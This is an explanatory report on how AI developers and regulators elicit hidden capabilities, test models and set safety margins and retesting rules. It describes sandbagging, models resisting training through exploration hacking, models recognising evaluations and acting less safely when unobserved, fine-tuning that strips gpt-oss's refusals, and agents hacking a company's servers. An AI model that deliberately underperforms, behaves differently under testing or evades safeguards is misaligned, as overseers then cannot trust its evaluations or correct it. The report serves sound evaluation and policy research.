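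Redwood Research points out that experiments with password-locked models can only test whether elicitation recovers a level of performance that researchers have already seen. Better locks would not remove this limit, because nobody can lock an ability that nobody knows how to bring out. Password-locked models test whether evaluators can find what a suitable prompt would have revealed, and they don't represent gains from new training, such as R1's over V3.

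The experiments are most useful for ruling out a procedure. One that can't recover an ability from a model with a crude password lock is unlikely to recover one from a more sophisticated model. Success against the lock is weaker evidence that a procedure works, though the evidence is stronger if the procedure succeeds on several kinds of lock. Redwood Research argues that consistent results on a few varied examples should be substantial evidence, since the theory predicts that exactly how a model hides an ability shouldn't matter much.

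### When training gives an upper bound

Redwood Research's essay discusses, in theory, when a developer may treat the score after elicitation as an upper bound on what a model will do in fixed conditions, leaving changes in those conditions to later tests.

Prompting can be enough to elicit a model's capabilities if the developer has trained it to help with any request and can argue that it isn't sandbagging on selected tasks. The developer might show that the model can't devise a sandbagging strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it fails harder questions more often than easier ones, as models normally do. Sandbagging on only a few tasks produces an odd pattern of scores, and training will probably correct a model that sandbags on many.

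Cedar weakens this argument. It imitated a real weaker model across many tasks, and its scores made the blue team less suspicious. The red team trained Cedar to do this, and a model would find it much harder without that training, but the case shows that ordinary-looking scores don't prove honest effort. For some abilities, a suspiciously low score would also be hard to recognise because nobody knows what score to expect. One example is how well a given model should be able to alter its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool.

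Fine-tuning can give a bound on a model's capability without assuming that the model is honest, but only if the training covers the kinds of task on which the model holds back and penalises holding back effectively enough to remove it.

Training will probably work when both conditions hold. If a model scores badly only because it is deliberately underperforming, ending that behavior is a simple change that immediately improves its results. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples, and the single-example results for long answers suggest that deliberate underperformance can be similarly easy to remove.

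#### When training misses the task

Dangerous tasks take a lot of work to design, so a developer may have only a few. Suppose there are ten, and the developer randomly assigns five to training and five to the final test. If a model holds back on only one, there is a 50% chance that training leaves that task out. If it holds back on two, the chance that training includes neither is 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%. A model with a reason to hide something would probably hold back on the most important task, such as secretly cooperating with other AIs.

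Developers may also keep the training and test tasks different, because training directly on a dangerous skill might teach it. This makes the training less likely to add new ability but more likely to miss hidden ability. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar had been holding back across many kinds of task. Training Oak on other kinds of task left its hacking score unchanged.

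Training and testing can differ even when they use the same tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue text that a person or another model wrote. A model that can recognise its own writing might imitate those examples during training and still hold back in testing, when it writes the answer itself. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model passages irregularly in the training text, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word. Developers could also watch for a growing difference between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

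#### When training doesn't penalise holding back

Human graders can only penalise a poor effort if they can tell that a better one was possible. They lose this ability with models far above human level. They can also lose it with weaker models, because a model may be worse than people overall but superhuman at one task. For example, it might be able to recognise the author of an anonymous social media account from their writing style. A tester in a hurry would not think to look for this ability, and would not know if the model had failed to use it.

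Human demonstrations can also fail because the best way for a model to do a task may be unlike anything a person would do. According to Redwood Research, AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Training a model to work like a person could therefore lower its score by keeping it from using its own advantages.

A ceiling near human level is easier to enforce in this respect than one far above it. Evaluators only need to know whether a model can reach the ceiling, not the most it could do. If the ceiling is the level of the best human experts, those experts can provide demonstrations, and evaluators can see whether training on them brings the model up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama-7B show why the demonstrators must be good enough, since weak examples left strong models looking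 weaker than they were. This reasoning doesn't cover dangerous tasks that the model might do in ways no expert would try.

#### When the penalty doesn't remove it

Even well-graded training can leave some hidden ability in place. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. Training also adjusts a model to improve its average result, so it does little to correct rare failures. If a model holds back on two tasks out of a thousand, fixing them barely changes the average, even if those two tasks determine whether the model is safe.

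Some abilities may not be trained directly. Training that lasted only days could give a future model the ability to keep learning over a month of work. Developers might have no practical way to train that ability over a full month, so the model could easily hide it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a bound either. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to resist it, and the models succeeded.

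### How often models recognise a test

To hide an ability only from evaluators, a model would need to know when they were testing it. Researchers have measured whether models know this by asking them, reading what they write while they work, and examining their internal activity. These methods give very different figures, partly because they measure different things.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, which were chosen because they worked well for that model. Its score for the transcript was the share of its answers that indicated a test.

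The researchers measured recognition with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model tested did best. OpenAI's models went from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released stronger ones since.

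These figures measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The figures also depend on the data. The real conversations came from public sources, which may differ from a company's traffic. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by others. Who wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none.

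A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many mistakes. It could, for example, identify about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real conversations for tests. If only one conversation in a thousand were a test, about 99.6% of the conversations it took for tests would be real. A model that held back whenever it suspected a test would underperform for about a fifth of its users, and the developer would notice. A model that held back only on rare, dangerous requests would avoid this problem, because few ordinary users make them.

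Models mention tests less often when nobody asks whether they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was readable. The model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and in 6% of episodes in which it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The reasoning summaries of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested occasionally wrote that they might be undergoing an evaluation, but at an extremely low rate. Both studies can miss models that recognise a test without writing it down.

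A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal that it has recognized a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16% in an evaluation of destructive coding and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. In roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test.

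Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't, which suggests that some tests make models look safer than they are. But suspicion doesn't seem to have changed its behaviour consistently. In one episode, the model guessed that refusing might be the right response in a simulated test, but decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to proceed and carried out the unsafe instruction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation.

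Most of this evidence is about whether models behave safely, and little is about whether they underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning gives evaluators some protection against this, even if a model recognises every test. A password-locked model in effect recognises every test, because evaluators' prompts lack the password, yet fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to unlock it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might also recognise training, perform well there to avoid further changes, and hold back elsewhere. Evaluators would then have to make the final test hard to distinguish from the training tasks, which is difficult when the most dangerous tasks are also the rarest.

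## Who can change a model after it is cleared, and when must it be tested again?

How much people can raise a cleared model's capability depends on their access to it. Who controls the weights also determines whether a regulator can correct a mistaken clearance.

### Four kinds of access

| Situation | Who can improve the model | Available methods | Can a regulator withdraw the clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
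| Use inside the laboratory only | The developer's staff | All | Yes, if the regulator learns of the problem |
| Service through an interface | The staff and every customer | All for staff; prompts, tools, scaffolds and sometimes fine-tuning for customers | Yes, because the developer can switch the service off |
| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone the thief shares them with | All that the thief can afford | Only for the developer's own copy |
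| Published weights | Anyone | All, and people can share the results | Not in any way that reaches existing copies |

Few people can improve a model that is still inside the laboratory, but they are the best equipped to do it because they have the training code, the data and the chips. DeepSeek itself, for example, built R1 on V3's base model. An unreleased model's elicitation gap can therefore grow quickly. The developer can stop improving the model at any time, but a regulator who relies on the developer for information may learn of a gain late.

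A company that serves its model through an interface can see what customers do with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Some interfaces also let customers change the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues noted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

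A developer may keep a version of the model without safeguards for research, and thieves would have good reason to look for it. The developer might never learn of the theft and could not see what the thief did next. Testing its own copy again would still help it estimate what the stolen copy could do.

Published weights reach people with very different resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four groups:

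- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks for getting past refusals.
- Skilled developers fine-tune the model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build scaffolds.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download. Removing safeguards may not require a professional team. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra calls it "pretty trivial and low-cost" for the open models her group tested. She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack.

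The largest open models are harder to misuse, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make a direct search harder.

A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model later turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the only remaining responses are changes outside the model, such as better defences.

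### Fixed and changing conditions

The Redwood Research essay on elicitation distinguishes deployments where the model and its environment stay the same from those where they change. Its rule that testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for gives a bound only when both stay the same.

The essay proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. Testers set up conditions at least as favourable to a misuser as today's, find the most the model can do, and repeat the tests when conditions change. They don't have to outdo the whole research community, because when somebody publishes a better scaffold, they can read the same paper as the lone terrorists they stand in for and so keep their advantage. They would be less reliable stand-ins for a government or a rival company with unpublished methods.

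After a model's weights are published, testers can still repeat the evaluation, and thousands of outsiders may help them. But if they find that the model has crossed the ceiling, nobody can withdraw it. The test before publication therefore has to cover methods that haven't been invented yet, which no team of testers can do. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one.

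They also say a model should be tested again after a material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or the way the developer releases it. Z.AI changed how it released GLM-5.3 several times. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then a wider group got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each step let new people work on the model with new methods, so a clearance for one step would not cover the next.

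Most of these triggers are changes by the developer. A capability ceiling would also need a trigger for outside advances, such as a new scaffold that raises the scores of similar models, because they can increase what people can get a model to do even if its developer hasn't changed it. Some companies retest at fixed intervals, but they would detect such an advance only at the next scheduled test.

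### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that other developers had mostly reported how often a released model refused unsafe requests, which gives little information about what attackers could do after retraining it.

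They assumed an adversary with strong machine-learning skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps seven figures in dollars to spend on computing. The adversary could not build such a model from scratch, more for lack of expertise than of chips. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a related chip, this would cost about $4.2 million, within the adversary's budget.

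The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. Next, they trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on specialist data, including material aimed at its weakest skill. The hacking version practised on 264 exercises. The researchers kept the professional-level exercises for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

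They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on biological risk | about 20% | Above the experts (about 0% as released, because it refused) |
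| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3, but below the experts |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 and the experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below o3 and the experts; above the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | none available | Three points below o3 |
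| Attacks on simulated networks | none available | 0% without help, like every model tested |

An evaluator who tested only the released model on the written answers would have recorded a zero, but the same model could beat the experts after training removed its refusals. Fine-tuning made little difference on hacking, where the model had never refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

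OpenAI tried other ways to raise the scores. Taking the most common answer from several attempts did not help in biology. In hacking, training on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. They think this would be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on live systems.

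OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights. The company also argued that the release would add little risk, because at least one other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models, so if anything they underestimated what people could already do with them.

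That comparison is less useful for a capability ceiling, which is an absolute limit. If every developer may publish a model slightly better than the last one, a series of small steps can cross the ceiling even if no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

The absolute results are also less certain than the phrase "worst case" suggests. OpenAI's model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds because better scaffolds could raise them substantially. Many of the failures came from poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too soon. A general fix could remove some of these failures, so they might count as spurious under METR's rules for failed runs. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly small training sets and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out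 of the original training data.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under an agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's account. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted 9 of METR's 17. OpenAI did not tell METR what scores would have counted as High. METR's review excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

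According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines described a similar test for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, so it too relied mainly on comparison with what was already public.

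### Whether testers have more access than users

A few dozen testers may have two or three weeks with a model that millions of people will then use for years. Some researchers argue that testers can make up for this only with an advantage that users lack, such as a version that never refuses or permission to fine-tune. A tester with a version that doesn't refuse can find capabilities that users might not reach until a year later, after discovering how to get around the refusals.

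Bowen and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, outside testers had mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other version. Their examples include METR's tests of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had published its own results for o1 with and without safeguards, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with them.

Testers can even have a weaker model or setup than users, as AISI probably did with its first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and ARC Prize did with its Standard harness. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more recent evaluation with better access. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model 22 days before the public release in November, including one with no biological safeguards and one that kept the model's own training but not the external filters. With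 the filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on one biosecurity test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, it refused every request, so a tester with ordinary access would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

Testers who can remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it have an advantage over customers, but that advantage disappears once the weights are public, because anyone can then do the same. Testers of an open model can be ahead only in skill, data, money or unpublished methods. OpenAI had such a lead when it tested gpt-oss, because it used its best internal training methods, but the lead lasts only until others catch up.

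### Whether retesting can replace a large margin

A developer that keeps its weights can argue that it doesn't need a large margin if it retests regularly, because the margin then has to cover only the gains people discover before the developer can react. Suppose better scaffolds raise a model's score by one point a month. If the regulator tests the model once and allows its use for three years, the margin must be 36 points. If the developer retests every three months and can withdraw the model within a month, four points are enough.

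This calculation assumes that no copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be about 14%. A thief could keep improving the stolen copy after the developer had withdrawn its own. A regulator who accepted the four-point margin would therefore be relying on the developer's computer security as much as on its tests.

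The calculation also assumes that gains arrive gradually. R1's jump over V3 on AIME came within a month of V3's release, so a quarterly test would have found it about two months late. Testing also takes time. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it first got access. The AI Futures Project's default forecast is that AI will go from the level of top human experts to superintelligence in two months. If so, a three-month interval between tests would be too long near the ceiling.

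Developers can shorten the delay by watching how customers use the model, since an unusually strong result may be the first sign of a new method. They can also retest as soon as a promising method appears instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. Neither precaution helps if the model causes harm before anyone notices that its capabilities have improved. OpenAI agents, for example, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Withdrawing a model after such an attack can prevent another, but it cannot undo the damage or recover anything the model has copied elsewhere.

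## Which margins and retesting rules are in use?

Anthropic published a numerical safety margin for the elicitation gap in September 2023 and withdrew it thirteen months later. Successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy record the change and the company's reasons. Google DeepMind also keeps a safety buffer but does not state its size. The EU has written a standard for how well companies must elicit a model's abilities.

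### A sixfold buffer

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs, and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing its ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

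A model also counted as level 3 if it could reach that standard with up to 1% of its total training cost spent on the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew. Anthropic reasoned that anyone who stole a model could remove its safety training for less than that, so refusing dangerous requests did not keep a model below level 3. DeepSeek's reasoning training cost roughly 5% as much as V3's training, so this limit would not have covered a gain like R1's.

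Anthropic committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute that would have produced the same model without any improvements in training methods. Anthropic proposed to track it by measures such as how well the model predicts unseen text. A new scaffold doesn't change that measure, so only the three-month test could detect its effect.

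Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous and aimed for a buffer of 6× in effective compute. If T is the level of effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, the tests should give their warning at T/6. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level and the company trains it four times further before testing it again:

4 × T/6 ≈ 0.67T

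The model would still be a third below the danger level, which leaves room for training to continue while evaluators work. A finished model that scored just below the warning level could gain a factor of 6 from later elicitation before it became dangerous. Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning training alone is about 10, which exceeds that margin.

Anthropic also said that if a released model turned out to be capable of passing the level 3 tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. If a model had already passed the danger level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

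### The first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reported how well it had kept to these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The evaluators had relied on observation and rough predictions because they had no method for predicting a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk.

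The late tests and the missing techniques both came from a three-month schedule, which Anthropic found made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. A rushed test leaves a larger elicitation gap on the day of the test. Anthropic chose a longer interval, although this gives outsiders more time to widen the gap afterwards.

### Six months and no surprises

Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the number with a burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. A model qualifies if automated tests in risky fields indicate a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Anthropic uses calendar time for the second test because it has no better way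 to measure those improvements.

A full assessment has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By widely accessible, Anthropic means techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. To make this case, its staff must:

- identify the most likely ways in which people could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
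- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- try to draw those skills out of a version without safety training, after at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and not refusing;
- make informal forecasts of how much better the model will do by the next assessment.

If they cannot make the case, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold and applies stronger safeguards, even when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

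The policy allows unspecified "headroom" in case a customer modifies the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or a thief improves a stolen copy in the months after testing. Anthropic admits that these effects are very hard to estimate. It says it dropped the 6× buffer and the 1% rule because new research can make specific methods obsolete, and because the science of evaluation is not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

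With the longer interval, growth between assessments could have exceeded the old sixfold buffer. Anthropic informally estimates that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year. Combined with a fourfold increase from training, that gives a total of 4 × 3^(1/4), or about 5.3, after three months and 4 × 3^(1/2), or about 6.9, after six months. The policy partly guards against this because a fourfold increase triggers a new assessment even if six months have not passed.

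The exception for surprising advances matters more than the interval. An assessment of V3 in December 2024 could have met this standard, because nobody had yet published the method that produced R1 a month later. The exception is reasonable if the rule is meant to judge whether a company acted responsibly. But a regulator enforcing a ceiling needs to know whether the model will stay below it, and a surprising advance can push the model over the ceiling as easily as a predictable one.

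Anthropic built another margin into version 2.2, based on task length. The threshold it was concerned about was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic tested for this indirectly, by checking whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It presumed that a model that failed was well short of the threshold. The test stopped being useful once models became good at such tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

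### Risk reports in place of margins

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models and some internal ones, including any that do large-scale research on their own. It describes the evidence on what each model can do and the protections in place, then explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

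The schedule keeps released models under review, but the policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger, the six-month count, the headroom or the detailed requirements for elicitation. It still calls for capability evaluations, and it calls for outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, but it now mentions elicitation only in the list of past changes. Anthropic's staff may still elicit as carefully as before, but the policy no longer commits them to a minimum standard.

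Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

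The other reasons were political. Governments had acted slowly on safety, and Anthropic doubted that one company could build the protections that later levels would require. It argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published on the day of the rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though people could easily take it for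 a binding promise.

A government that could bind every developer would remove the worry about competitors, but it would still face ambiguous tests. Anthropic spent more than two years trying to establish whether its models had crossed thresholds it had defined itself, and a regulator would have the same difficulty with a line drawn at human level.

### The EU's standard for testing

The European Union addresses the quality of elicitation in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

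According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must match what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning and improved prompts. The rule sets no numerical requirements for any of these. The institute compared the rule with what eight developers had reported about their 2025 models, and recorded practices including flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts at each question in weapons-related tests.

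Matching likely misusers is close to Redwood Research's condition for a test that bounds risk, and it should narrow the part of the elicitation gap caused by too little effort. Because the standard refers to the state of the art, a company that retested a model would have to use any better method published since the last test.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them. Under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, the company decides whether to withdraw a model.

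### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to design tests with a safety buffer large enough to cover the time between rounds of evaluation. In the April 2026 version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company builds this buffer into alert thresholds. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections, and sets a lower alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

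Suppose the critical level corresponds to 70% on some test, and Google DeepMind expects scores to rise by ten percentage points before it assesses the model again. The alert threshold then has to be 60% or lower. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold, but its account of the evaluation process doesn't give the amount of progress the threshold allows for.

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, with an exception for low-risk uses such as small groups of trusted testers. It then checks for a material increase in capability after each round of post-training, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. These checks follow the company's own changes to the model, so if outsiders find a better scaffold for an unchanged model, it would have to notice through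 its monitoring of released models or its reviews of outside evaluations.

Google DeepMind sees the possibility that others may work much harder than its own testers at eliciting dangerous capabilities as a reason for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than its own staff. There, it may also judge a model by how much it speeds up the company's own work. This is a sensible use of evidence that outside testers lack, but it depends on the company having found the best ways to use its model.

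When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually involving stronger protections. If the company concludes the model is still far from the critical level, it may reset the threshold. This can correct for a test that was too easy, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has crossed it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

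METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework is in its second version. These policies can be hard to check from outside. In its review of gpt-oss, OpenAI did not tell METR which scores would have counted as "High", so METR could not calculate how far the model's scores were from that threshold.

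### The rules side by side

The table compares the three versions of Anthropic's policy with Google DeepMind's current framework.

| Policy | When a new assessment is due | Size and unit of the margin | Who checks | If a model crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | After 4× effective compute, and every three months | 6×, in effective compute | Staff, who report to the board and an outside trust | Pause training until safeguards are ready |
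| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | After 4× effective compute, or six months of new elicitation methods | Unspecified headroom for the months after testing | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; an outside firm reviews procedure about once a year | Add safeguards; if that is impossible, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable release | None | The same two officers; outside review in some cases | Explain the risk; delay only in stated circumstances |
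| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Before a new model's first release, and after material gains in later versions | A buffer of unstated size, set through alert thresholds | Company staff, with outside experts as needed | Prepare a response, usually more safeguards, or reset the alert threshold |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the annual outside review covered whether the company had followed its own procedures, but not whether it had judged a model's capabilities correctly. Version 3.4 requires outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the published report leaves out important information. The trust that oversees the policy can also request a review.

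### Safeguards and bans

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the developer must normally protect it better, whereas crossing a capability ceiling would make the model illegal to use. A margin that works for these thresholds may therefore be the wrong size for a ceiling.

Beginning in May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to some models because it was unsure whether they had crossed a capability threshold. The protections included better security and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic could be this cautious because the protections came at what it reports was a reasonable cost. Customers could still use a model that was actually below the threshold. Under a capability ceiling, the same caution would have taken the model away from everyone, including the researchers who needed it to study alignment.

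A mistaken clearance is also more serious under Plan A. A developer that finds its model is above a threshold can often add safeguards and keep it running. Plan A already relies on its guards and monitors, so if a model turned out to be well above the ceiling, the regulator might have no stronger protection to add.

How these changes affect the margin depends on their relative size. Let p be the probability that a model's reachable capability lies over the line, S the cost of stopping a model that is actually below it, and D the cost of clearing one that is actually above it. Clearing the model has an expected cost of pD, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. The regulator should therefore stop it when

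p > S / (S + D)

If unnecessary safeguards cost a company 1 unit and missing ones cost 100, the company should add safeguards once the probability that they are needed exceeds about 1%. If a ban raises the cost of a false stop to 20 but a false clearance still costs 100, the regulator should tolerate a probability of up to about 17%, which calls for a smaller margin. If the cost of a false clearance also rises, to 2,000, the tolerable probability falls back to about 1%. A regulator who copies a company's margin is therefore assuming that both costs rise in proportion.

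The companies also take their competitors into account. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from a model if publicly available models are similarly capable and less well protected. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. A ceiling could not include such a rule, because once one developer exceeded it, all the others would be allowed to do the same.

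## How large a margin would a ceiling need?

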